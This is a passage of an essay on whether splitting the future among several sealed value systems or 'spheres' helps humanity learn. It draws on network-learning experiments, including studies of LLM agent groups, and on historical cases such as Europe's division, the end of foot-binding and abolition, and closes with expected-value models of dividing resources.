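*The Reified Referent*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example that closely resembles two spheres with no contact. Two beings live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In one world, the first gets a foot massage while the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. All of these experiences are equally good. On the saturation view, the first world is better, although neither being could tell the difference. The essay argues that this makes sense only if we imagine a spectator who sees both rooms and enjoys the contrast. But its author admits to being puzzled, because nobody experiences the sum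 of everyone's wellbeing or the inequality between two sealed rooms either, yet many people think that at least one of these matters.

MacAskill considers "cheap suffering" the strongest argument against his view. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, then once there is enough suffering of one kind, adding more hardly makes the world worse, even though it is just as bad for each new victim. He could leave suffering undiscounted, but then enough lives that fall just short of being worth living would outweigh any utopia. The problem would arise less often if the discount began only at astronomical numbers, but it would still exist.

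Other readers pointed out that the repugnant conclusion returns if the barely good lives contain great joys and great pains that almost cancel out. MacAskill accepts this for the version he prefers, which counts experiences rather than whole lives, but he does not find it repugnant. An infinite universe also poses a problem, because every kind of experience might already be saturated, and then nothing anyone did would matter. He would prefer to solve this by counting further good experiences as infinitely small improvements, which would break ties between otherwise equal worlds, but that seems a very weak reason to help anyone.

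People who reject value in patterns can still care about variety for what it does for individuals. One of the newsletter's readers doubted that the copies in Homogeneity would be as happy as MacAskill supposes, because they would never meet anyone different from themselves. Benefits of that kind depend on contact, so the same differences would do more good among neighbours than between two spheres. Differences between sealed spheres would bring no such benefit.

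## When do separate groups discover more than one connected group?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for learning by comparing ways of life. He thought that fallible people need "different experiments of living" to find out in practice what each way of life is worth.

Mill had been through such an experiment himself, according to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991). His father brought him up on Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he worked for came about. He realised he would not, and became depressed. Reading Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover. Anderson argues that Bentham's theory could explain neither the depression nor the recovery, while a theory that gave feeling and beauty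 a higher kind of value could explain both. On her account, a way of life fails its test when it disappoints people who sincerely follow it in ways that a rival can explain and it cannot. Mill could run this test without emigrating because he could get a book at home by somebody who saw life differently.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, that competition between firms is useful because nobody knows in advance which product people want or which method is cheapest. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he had already applied this idea to groups that live by different rules, since people can gradually take up the rules that work better. But losses force a firm to change or close, and it is less obvious what would force a society to do so.

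### What an experiment needs before anyone can learn from it

Suppose one society expects adults to take in their elderly parents and another pays for care homes. People can learn from comparing them only if the societies really differ and chose independently. If both had opened care homes because the same AI system advised it, their agreement would be little better evidence than one society's choice. The results must also be visible, which requires honest figures on how long old people live, how lonely they are and what happens to their daughters' careers. People need a shared way of judging those results, and each society must be free to copy the other's arrangement or abandon its own.

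Contact between the two societies lets people see and copy the results, but it also tends to reduce variation and independence. For about twenty years, researchers have studied how much contact is best, mostly using computer simulations and small laboratory groups.

### How a connected group can settle too early

Some problems, which researchers call rugged, have many fairly good solutions that no small change can improve, even though better solutions exist. Lazer and Friedman, in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, simulated 100 people working on a rugged problem made up of twenty yes-or-no choices whose effects depended on one another. In each round, people looked at the solutions of those they were linked to. If they saw a better solution than their own, they copied it whole. Otherwise, they tried a small change to their own and kept it if it helped. A group with links between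 everyone improved fastest at first, but ended up with worse solutions than a group arranged in a line, whose members saw only their immediate neighbours' solutions.

The connected group goes wrong because one person finds a fairly good solution and everybody copies it. All 100 then make small changes to that solution, and nobody explores the region where a better one lies. In the line, the solution spreads one neighbour at a time, so people further away keep improving their own solutions, and some may end up with a better one.

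Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found a similar effect among simulated researchers who learn from evidence instead of copying. They choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether the new one is slightly better or worse. In each round, every researcher gives 1,000 patients the drug they prefer, then updates their belief using their own results and those of linked colleagues. If they all come to prefer the old drug, nobody tests the new one again and the mistake is permanent. In groups of three to ten, more links led to faster agreement but made the group less likely to settle on the better drug. With many links, a run of bad luck puts everybody off the new drug at once, whereas with few links somebody usually keeps testing it. In a 2010 version of the model, the group benefited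 from having divided opinions for a while, which researchers call transient diversity. Either missing links or stubborn researchers can keep opinions divided.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that less connected groups do better only on hard problems. They varied the new drug's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the number of patients from 1 to 6,000 and the number of researchers from 4 to 100, and ran each combination at least 10,000 times. With ten researchers and 1,000 patients each, a ring of researchers beat a fully connected group by less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and had no advantage at 52.5%. The advantage disappears because misleading results become rarer as the new drug's success rate rises. If the drug works 50.1% of the time, about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients will have fewer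 than 500 successes, making it look worse than the old drug. At 52.5%, only about 5% will.

Large groups also gained little accuracy from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and a 50.1% success rate, fully connected groups found the better drug in 99.12% of runs and rings found it in every run, but the rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected groups. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that researchers would do better to keep testing an option that looks unpromising, or to demand more evidence before they settle, than to cut communication. Wu and O’Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that preserve diversity can also delay agreement on a successful theory.

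Comparisons between societies are few, slow and noisy, so societies may well be in the narrow range where less contact helps discovery. But a single society could get much the same protection by paying some of its towns to keep an unfashionable arrangement.

### How partly separate groups combine what they find

Separate groups can avoid an early mistake, and they may also make different discoveries that are worth more together. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested this with 144 students in Montpellier, in groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to make a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients. Certain mixtures unlocked new ingredients along one of two paths, and each success made further steps along the same path more rewarding. To go beyond the third ingredient on either path, a player had to combine it with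 the third ingredient from the other path.

In twelve fully connected groups, all six players saw one another's results after every attempt. In the other twelve groups, which were partly connected, players worked in three separate pairs for the first 36 attempts, then single players visited other pairs for three attempts at a time. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups found both key ingredients, and all seven then combined them. None of the fully connected groups found both, though half found one and a third found the other. The fully connected groups were ahead early on, but they reached their best remedies after only 35 attempts on average and did not improve on them.

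In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to take the same path, so visitors had nothing new to bring. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but the less successful ones abandoned theirs too soon, after the first visits. Because Derex and Boyd designed the task so that the best remedies needed both paths, we cannot infer from the experiment how often real problems are like this.

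Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, varied that assumption in a simulation of 600 people living in one group or in 5, 10 or 60 equal groups. Inventions formed a branching tree, and people usually copied complex inventions less accurately than simple ones. When people could build on an invention without knowing about other branches, the single group reached the highest complexity, because it had so many learners that somebody always copied correctly. Five groups of 120 did best when a further step required some knowledge of other branches, and ten groups of 60 did best when it required a lot. Sixty groups of ten lost complex inventions before they could build on them.

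The benefit also depended on how often people visited other groups. In the simulation with ten groups, complexity fell as the chance of visiting another group rose from 1% to 10% per step, because the groups became alike before they found different things. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports a similar pattern among real players since the Second World War. They used the widest variety of openings when they belonged to many small communities, and the variety declined as they joined fewer, larger ones. This is evidence only about variety, since players may have used fewer openings because they had correctly discarded the bad ones.

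Contact can also vary over time. In *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities. People who constantly saw one another's routes had better answers on average than people working alone, but their best answers were worse. Groups whose members saw one another's routes only from time to time got most of both benefits. This suggests letting people and ideas cross between spheres regularly but not constantly.

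### When more connection helps

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) found the opposite of what Lazer and Friedman had predicted. They asked groups of 16 people to search a map for the point with the highest payoff over 15 rounds. Each group was arranged in one of eight networks. Everyone saw the results of three other people, but information could cross some networks in fewer steps. Groups in these networks earned more, even on rugged maps. Derex and Boyd point out that players could jump to any point on the map at any time, so one lucky guess could get a group off a minor peak. Such jumps are impossible when each invention depends on an earlier one. All eight networks were also connected, so the experiment did not compare separate groups with a single large one.

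*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) offers a way to reconcile such results. In its model, people can copy one another's solutions or collaborate, using their different perspectives to find solutions that neither would have reached alone. Sparse networks do better when people mostly copy, and dense networks do better when people mostly collaborate. A border between spheres might therefore help by limiting the copying of finished answers, but harm joint research.

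Members of an AI group may also be too alike for any network to help much. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated Mason and Watts's game with 16 copies of an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, on the same eight networks and 60 new maps. It found no sign that sparse networks did better on the more rugged maps. Without an instruction about where to begin, the agents chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. Adding one sentence that instructed them to start at random raised their average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100, more than three times the difference made by the choice of network. The centre start may be peculiar to this model and prompt, but it illustrates how little it helps to separate groups of AI systems that all start with the same idea.

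Open-ended work shows a similar pattern. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents write more than 10,000 research proposals. Increasing a team from three agents to seven raised the effective number of distinct proposals only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Discussions started with more variety when agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, and splitting the team into subgroups preserved more disagreement later. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1 stayed within much the same narrow range of ideas however the team was organized. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of such research, concludes that AI agents do best in moderately sparse networks, where useful information spreads but mistakes don't reach everybody. Derex and colleagues found something similar in their simulation of people.

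### Hanson's argument that too few cultures are left

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and many blog posts that humanity owes its success mainly to cultural evolution. Groups tried different norms, and those with better norms grew or were imitated, often without anyone understanding why the norms worked. This process needs many cultures, strong pressure on them, and change slow enough for selection to remove mistakes.

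Hanson thinks all three have weakened. A few centuries ago, the world had many thousands of small peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war destroyed some while others spread. These cultures have since merged into nations, whose elites increasingly share a single world culture. Wealth and peace allow even badly adapted cultures to survive, and activists change norms faster than before. Hanson therefore expects shared norms to drift in harmful directions, and his main example is falling birth rates. Technology and business methods largely escape the problem because many firms still compete. If nothing changes, he expects small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to eventually replace today's dominant culture.

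His account explains why having many rivals matters, but selection favours whatever survives and spreads, which may not be good. A culture can spread by conquering its neighbours or by giving women no choice but to raise large families. Some changes that lower birth rates, such as women's freedom to have careers, may still be improvements.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a small example of selection going wrong. The study used three games in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player can gain by being selfish. It assumed that people choose strategies for their AI agents by copying whoever earns most. In large groups, this led to mostly selfish strategies and low welfare in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups preserved some cooperation in two of the three. A good outcome therefore depended partly on competition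 between small groups, and a few very large spheres would be a poor substitute for those groups.

### What two or three protected spheres would offer

We can estimate how much is lost when there are few societies by making two assumptions. The first is that each society independently takes one of two equally attractive paths, like the pairs in Montpellier. The second is that the quality of societies follows a bell curve, which lets us calculate how far above average the best one is likely to be.

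| Number of societies | Chance that all take the same path | Expected lead of the best over the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.54 |
| 100 | almost zero | 2.51 |

Three societies are clearly better than two, though still far from ten. The 25% chance that all three take one path matches what happened in Montpellier, where three of the twelve partly connected groups had all their pairs on one path. If every society has a 70% chance of taking the same path, perhaps because their AI systems give similar advice, the chance that they all take one path rises to 58% for two societies and 37% for three.

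The last column shows what the other societies could gain by copying the best one, but protected spheres might never copy it. A sphere with a secure military and an economy run by AI systems need not fear conquest, bankruptcy or the loss of its workers. This protection is very valuable, since nobody should want AI powers to test their cultures by war. But it also lets a sphere keep bad norms indefinitely, so whether it learned from the others would depend entirely on its willingness to change.

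Even willing spheres would find it hard to learn from a single comparison, because they would also differ in pensions, climate, food and much else. A single sphere with a thousand towns could let half of them, chosen by lot, try care homes, and then compare the average results of the two halves. But it would have to let the towns make other decisions for themselves and give them AI advisers that did not all recommend the same thing, and a uniform sphere would do neither.

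However, a town cannot test a different currency, constitution or army, or a different rule about who controls the most powerful AI systems. For questions like these, two or three spheres would be much better than one, even if people learned from them slowly and remained unsure what caused the results.

### Questions without an agreed score

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with a score that everybody accepts. The students in Montpellier saw a score for each remedy, and Zollman's patients either recover or do not. Moral questions have no such score. The two societies in the care example might publish honest figures showing that parents are less lonely in one and daughters have better careers in the other. Each could conclude from the same figures that it was doing better. More data would not settle the matter, because they disagree about how much each result counts.

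This limit applies more to some questions than to others. Nearly everyone wants fewer children to die and fewer people to go hungry, so societies with very different values can learn from one another how to achieve this. Anderson's account also allows for some learning about values themselves, because people can discover that a life they believed in disappoints them. But they then need to be able to admit the disappointment and hear a rival explanation for it. Mill had Wordsworth's poetry to read, but somebody in a uniform sphere might find no such alternative and conclude that something was wrong with them.

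People can misjudge a practice even when it has a measurable purpose. Saral, Singh and colleagues showed in an experiment that costly, ineffective solutions can develop and last because they appeal to people, which may help explain why bloodletting and divination persisted. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) found that people who inherited a theory explored fewer alternatives, whether or not the theory was accurate. If everyone in a sphere grows up with one theory of the good life, they may overlook evidence from another sphere.

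When results are judged by taste, separate groups may simply develop different tastes. *Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms in Experimental Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which people selected and reproduced pieces of music. Selection made the music more pleasant and complex, and a network divided into clusters produced distinct musical cliques. The cliques added variety, but this didn't establish whose music was best. Two spheres might similarly develop different ideas of what children owe their parents, and each idea would seem right to the people who grew up with it.

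## What does history show about rival societies as experiments?

Societies have lived by rival rules for centuries, much longer than the afternoon a laboratory group takes to solve a small puzzle. Historians can check whether anyone learned from the differences. The longest-running case is the contrast between a divided Europe and a united China.

### Why Europe stayed divided

Around 1500, one emperor ruled China, while Europe had hundreds of kingdoms, republics and principalities. Many scholars think this division helped Europe produce modern science and industry. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) simulated the growth of states using only geography, climate and farmland, and Europe still stayed divided. This gives a reason to doubt that Europe was divided because its people were already unusually independent-minded and resisted a single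 ruler.

Their model splits the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of about a day's walk, and starts each one as an independent state in 1000 BCE. In every five-year step, neighbouring hexagons may fight, most often where the land is fertile. The state with more productive land usually wins, but mountains and extreme temperatures make stalemates more likely, and border areas sometimes break away. They ran the model 30 times, each time up to the year 1500.

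Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measured unity by adding up the squares of each state's share of the territory, the same sum used earlier to find the effective number of value systems. In their model, the sum came close to 1 in China, which means a single state, and stayed near 0.2 in western Europe, equivalent to five states of equal size. Mountains and seas separate several fertile regions in Europe, whereas northern China has one large fertile plain. When they removed the obstacles, Europe also united, but some centuries after China. The two regions united at a similar pace only when they also made all land equally fertile.

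The historian Philip Hoffman had objected that China is more mountainous than Europe, but in the model the position of the mountains matters more than their number. The model is a weaker reply to the political scientist Victoria Hui, who argues from China's own long periods of division that chance played a large part. The model also leaves out the role of ideas. The coasts and mountains that kept Europe divided may also have encouraged trade and seafaring, so we cannot credit division with everything that followed.

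### Many rulers and one community of scholars

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe benefited from being both politically divided and intellectually connected. Scholars across the continent exchanged letters and books, at first mostly in Latin, through a network they called the Republic of Letters. According to a review of the book in Times Higher Education, no single state could "turn off the lights", because thinkers in trouble could find refuge abroad and courts competed to host the most famous ones.

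Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant, moved to Rotterdam and edited a journal with readers in many countries. The Inquisition had confined Galileo to his house and forbidden him to publish, but his manuscript reached a printer in Leiden, who published *Two New Sciences* in 1638. Foreign readers could also preserve an unpopular idea. An English doctor quoted by VoxEU recalled that all the schools of Europe condemned William Harvey's discovery of the circulation of the blood before eminent physicians confirmed it.

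China's rulers had more power to decide what ambitious people studied. Men who wanted a government career had to pass examinations on the Confucian classics, so generations of the most able students spent their youth on the same books. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues note that such a system could produce efficient officials for a farming empire but not a scientific revolution. A single AI tutor for everyone in a sphere might have a similar effect, starting at a much younger age.

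The historian Walter Scheidel dates Europe's advantage much earlier, to the fall of Rome and the failure of later rulers to rebuild its empire. According to Reason, he means that power was divided within each state as well as between states, which made it harder for any elite to stop an experiment. Europe therefore had rival states, variety within them, and scholars and books that crossed their borders. We cannot learn from Europe what rival states would achieve without internal variety and exchange across borders, both of which sealed, uniform spheres would lack.

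Critics also doubt that division mattered as much as Mokyr and Scheidel think. India and Southeast Asia spent long periods divided without industrialising. The Song dynasty (960–1279) ruled most of the Chinese population for much of that time, and China developed movable type and gunpowder weapons under it. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz gives more credit to Britain's conveniently located coal and to the land Europeans took in the Americas. Mokyr himself thinks Europe was lucky. The blog post *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (2017) quotes his view that fairly small changes in history could have left the continent under a Catholic regime hostile to new ideas.

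Europe's division also did great harm. The Thirty Years' War alone killed perhaps five million people or more between 1618 and 1648. Scheidel sees military competition as one source of better institutions, so part of the benefit came from the same rivalry that caused the deaths. European powers also competed overseas through conquest and the slave trade, which harmed people who gained almost nothing from the Republic of Letters. Unity did not guarantee peace either, since the Taiping civil war in China killed some 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s.

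### How foot-binding ended

Faster science doesn't imply better morals. A better test of moral learning is whether societies have given up cruel practices because they saw other societies live without them.

For centuries, most Chinese families broke and bound their daughters' feet from about the age of six, which left women in pain and barely able to walk. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains that even parents who hated the practice continued it because men would not marry a woman with natural feet. A family that stopped alone ruined its daughter's prospects. Manchu rulers tried to abolish foot-binding in 1665 and failed. Liberal scholars condemned it throughout the nineteenth century, with no apparent effect.

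In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise was crucial because it gave unbound daughters husbands. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the rate of foot-binding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero by 1919.

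In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah emphasises the role of national shame in ending footbinding in China. *Review of THE HONOR CODE* recounts that Chinese critics had long had arguments against the practice, but members of the elite acted only when they learned that foreigners were passing around photographs of women's tiny feet. The reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that nothing made the Chinese "objects of ridicule so much as footbinding". A review published by the Carnegie Council objects that Appiah reduces honour to a concern for reputation. If the motive was only reputation, the moral lesson is less secure, because a country that worries about ridicule will also drop harmless customs that powerful foreigners despise.

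Internal dissent, foreign example and force all helped end foot binding. Chinese dissenters supplied the arguments and most of the campaign's members. Foreigners supplied an example and the idea of a pledge, which missionaries had borrowed from American campaigners against alcohol. Force played a less direct part in China, where defeats by Britain and Japan had let in missionaries and shaken the elite's confidence. It was more direct in Taiwan, because Japan ruled the island and banned foot binding there in 1915. The share of adult women in Taiwan with bound feet fell from 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920, according to *What led to the demise of foot binding*.

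Economic change may explain part of footbinding's decline. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue that binding kept girls sitting at handwork such as spinning, and that it lost its purpose when factory cloth made this work worthless. Their explanation fits the villages better than the urban elite, whose daughters did not need to spin for a living. If it is right, the campaigners deserve less credit than Mackie and Appiah give them.

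### The slave trade and plural marriage

Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807 owed more to people inside the country than to examples from outside it. In 1792, Quakers and other campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a child and later bought his freedom, described the trade in a book that sold widely in Britain. Outside influence also helped. Thomas Clarkson, who gathered much of the campaign's evidence, had learned about the trade from the pamphlets of Anthony Benezet, a Quaker teacher in Philadelphia.

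In a 2014 lecture on British abolition, Elizabeth Anderson argues that powerful people reason badly about practices that benefit them, so moral argument is seldom enough. They also need to face open opposition from the people those practices harm. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in the winter of 1831–32, and Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Anderson treats emancipation as an experiment in living because it tested the slaveholders' predictions about what freed people would do.

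British force did a lot to make other countries give up the slave trade, though foreign force had played little part in Britain's own decision to do so. The Royal Navy seized some 1,600 slave ships over about half a century. Brazil banned the import of slaves in 1831 but largely ignored the law. In 1850, British warships entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships, and within months Brazil passed a ban that it enforced. Brazil's own abolitionists had achieved little against the trade until then.

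In the Mormon case, force was decisive. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints had publicly taught plural marriage since 1852, and most Americans were appalled. Decades of living beside monogamous neighbours did not persuade the Church to stop. Some members objected, and a few women who had left plural marriages published accounts of their misery, but in 1870 thousands of Mormon women gathered in Salt Lake City to defend the practice. Congress then made it easier to prosecute husbands, and courts sent more than a thousand men to prison. An 1887 law dissolved the Church as a corporation, allowed the government to seize most of its property and took the vote from Utah's women. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure in May 1890, and in September the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, advised members to obey the law.

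Some families moved to Mexico or Canada to keep practising polygamy, and some leaders quietly allowed new plural marriages until a stricter ban in 1904. The Church now expels members who practise it. The government forced people to change their behaviour first, and their beliefs changed over a generation or two. This makes it hard to tell moral progress from conquest, because a government could use the same methods to end a good practice.

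A sphere that was both uniform and sealed would have neither dissenters like Kang Youwei nor the foreign photographs that embarrassed him. Then only force could change it, and a well-armed AI power could deter that. Opening the border might not be enough. In China and Britain, foreign examples brought change through local people who already had doubts, so a uniform sphere could receive plenty of news from abroad and have hardly anyone who wanted to act on it.

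### Trials that governments run on purpose

Governments can also test policies deliberately, as China has done. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to trace 633 policy trials between 1980 and 2020. The central government announced each trial, and selected provinces, cities or counties carried it out. Just over half of the policies later became national.

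The trials had two serious flaws. In 80.7% of them, the places chosen were richer on average than the others, whereas random selection would give about 50%. Local politicians also worked unusually hard to make the trials succeed, because success helped their careers. Each trial raised local spending in the relevant policy area by about 5%, and this increase did not occur when the policy went national.

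The central government did not fully correct for either flaw. Wang and Yang looked at counties that received unexpected income from land sales during a trial. The windfall had nothing to do with the policy, but if it doubled a county's land income, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. When policies spread to the rest of the country, their effect on economic growth was 74% smaller than during the trials. One reform gave counties more control over their budgets. Richer counties joined early and grew faster under it, but poorer counties did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out nationwide.

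Two spheres would be an even less representative sample than China's trial sites. Each would also have strong reasons to make its way of life look successful, and no central government could check its figures. If one sphere reported that its people were happy and its old people well cared for, the other could not easily tell whether the policy or the extra effort was responsible.

China's record also suggests that new ideas can come from within a sphere, not only from differences between spheres. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced policies through 3.7 million Chinese documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80% of new policy ideas began with local governments. A one-party state with an official ideology can evidently test many ways of reaching its goals. But local governments mostly tested means, such as insurance for farmers or carbon trading, and nobody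 tested a different party or religion.

A central power can also stop rewarding local ideas. Before 2013, Chinese officials who introduced more new policies were more likely to win promotion. After that, the advantage disappeared, and officials advanced by carrying out central orders quickly. Local governments became twice as likely to copy Beijing's instructions word for word, and some built wind farms in provinces with little wind. Luo and colleagues estimate that, for industrial policy, the costs of this centralisation were more than four times its benefits. They also found that cities whose leaders were competing for the same promotions learned less from each other. The rulers of hostile spheres have far more reason to ignore a rival's good ideas than officials protecting their careers within one country.

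### Learning only from your own side

American states are better placed than AI spheres to learn from one another. They share a language and a federal government, publish their results, and let people move freely between them. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) studied how 602 laws spread among the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. For each state that had not yet passed a law, they tested whether the most similar states had passed that law more often than chance would predict. They measured similarity by distance, by population and economy, by presidential votes, and by which party controlled the state government.

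Until the 1990s, the laws of nearby states best predicted which laws a state would adopt, and party control had no consistent effect. Since 2000, party control has been the strongest predictor. In the 2010s, a state had roughly a 5% chance of adopting a given law in a given year. DellaVigna and Kim's estimates imply that this chance rose to about 7% if the law had spread widely among nearby states, and about 9% if it had spread widely among states run by the same party. Differences in what voters wanted explained very little of the party effect.

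The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is a clear example. The federal government offered to pay the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and about 90% afterwards. Republican-voting states had more people who stood to benefit, but they joined later or not at all. When Medicaid began in 1966, a state's politics did not predict when it joined.

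Most of these results are correlations, though DellaVigna and Kim also found that states passed more of a party's favoured laws once that party took full control. They could judge effectiveness only for a small group of laws that economists had studied. Within that group, party control now affects which states adopt a policy, whether or not the policy works. This suggests that states are less likely to adopt an effective policy when it comes from states run by the other party, though it doesn't prove that they ignore results.

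The problem would be worse with only two spheres, because neither would have a like-minded neighbour to copy. A Republican state that refuses to copy California can still learn from Texas or Florida. A third sphere would help only if its outlook was close enough to that of at least one of the others.

But ideological rivalry can sometimes push a society to improve. During the Cold War, Soviet propaganda publicised racial segregation in the United States. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that discrimination was damaging the country's standing abroad, and urged it to rule against segregated schools. The legal historian Mary Dudziak argues in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that such worries helped the civil rights movement, though they also encouraged the government to treat some Black critics as disloyal. As with foot-binding, foreign criticism helped people who were already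 campaigning at home. The criticism also mattered because both superpowers wanted to impress newly independent countries, an audience that would not exist if two spheres covered the whole world.

### Judging the past by the values that won

These cases are few, and writers have often picked them because they ended well. The comparison between Europe and China is a single case, and running a simulation 30 times does not add more cases. For every practice that ended after foreigners criticised it, there may be several that continued despite similar criticism or spread because powerful countries favoured them.

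We also call these changes progress because we hold the values that won. If slaveholding powers had won instead, their historians might describe abolition as a dangerous experiment that sensible countries had rejected. People still disagree about whether Congress protected women or persecuted a religion when it banned plural marriage. A partial check is whether people return to the old practice once they can compare the two. Chinese families did not go back to binding feet, but by then nobody would have rewarded them for it. The evidence against slavery is stronger because enslaved people ran away and rebelled while it was still legal and respectable, so we do not have to rely on later generations' judgement. Even this kind of evidence might be missing in a sphere that shaped its people's wants from childhood.

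None of the societies in these cases had AI. With automated surveillance, the Inquisition might have found Galileo's manuscript before it left Italy. But AI translation could let a farmer read foreign books that once reached only scholars who knew Latin. The past gives little guidance on which effect would be stronger, because no earlier government could run translation, schooling and policing on the same system.

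## Does dividing the future among several value systems raise its expected value?

We cannot learn from history how often a society's values are right, but we can assume that each sphere has some chance of being right and work out whether humanity would do better with one sphere or several. In the earlier example of two equally risky value systems, dividing the world between them did not change the expected outcome. That result holds only if half the world's resources can achieve exactly half as much good as all of them.

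### One sphere or four

Suppose each sphere has a 20% chance of having the right values, independently of the others. A sphere with the right values uses its land, energy and computing as well as anyone could, and one with the wrong values produces nothing of value. The best possible outcome counts as 1. MacAskill (2025) points out in the essay series *Better Futures* that people who don't believe in objective moral facts can read "right" as whatever they would want after ideal reflection.

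If value is proportional to resources, a single sphere with a 20% chance of having the right values has an expected value of 0.2. Four equal spheres with the same chance contribute 0.05 each, so the total is still 0.2. Division only makes extreme outcomes rarer. The chance that no sphere has the right values falls from 80% to 41%, and the chance that every sphere has them falls from 20% to 0.16%.

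Now suppose that a quarter of all resources is enough to achieve nearly all possible value. Only one of the four spheres then needs to be good, so the expected value is the probability that at least one is, which is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59.

| Equal, independent spheres | Expected value if value is proportional to resources | Expected value if a quarter is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
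| 3 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

The reader OscarD stated the general rule in a comment on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a post by MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse. Drawing power-holders at random from a smaller group does not change how much power good people hold on average, but it makes the amount more variable. This variability is bad if having 10% of all power in good hands is less than ten times as good as having 1%. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he and Moorhouse had meant. OscarD added that people who seek power tend to have worse values, in which case concentrating power would also lower the average.

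This is an argument for many independent attempts, which need not be in different spheres. Suppose two spheres each contain ten equal groups with their own values and resources, and that value rises in proportion to the share of the world's resources held by groups with the right values, until that share reaches a quarter. The expected value is then 0.73, about twice the 0.36 for two uniform spheres. Twenty such groups in a single sphere would also give 0.73. Groups in the same sphere probably share some mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but it would fall to 0.36 only if the ten groups in each sphere were always right or wrong together.

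### Could a quarter of the future be enough?

On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the usual example. On a bounded view, value has a ceiling, however many resources there are. If the ceiling is low, a future with a hundred billion happy, free people living in our solar system might be nearly as good as the best possible future.

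MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most bounded views behave like linear ones in practice. The universe is probably so large that it contains many other civilisations. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity can move the total along only a tiny stretch of the curve, which is nearly straight. The 0.59 figure requires a ceiling on the difference that humanity makes instead. They think such views are hard to defend, partly because these views can favour a gamble that is less likely to produce a good universe.

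But linear views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of that happy solar system. Many people will not accept this, and those who find it absurd have some reason to keep looking for a bounded view that works. The zeros in the model can also mislead. Moorhouse warns in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be far better than today's world.

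The gain from division also depends on how hard it is to be right. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be the product of many factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that one serious flaw can ruin it. If a sphere must settle five questions correctly and has a 70% chance on each, it succeeds 17% of the time, which is close to the model's 20%. With a hundred such questions, its chance is so small that four times it is still practically zero. Carl Shulman objected in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025) that if the future is that fragile, people who improve some factors will still get many others wrong. MacAskill replied that this would be true of a hundred factors but perhaps not of five.

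### Mistakes that every sphere makes

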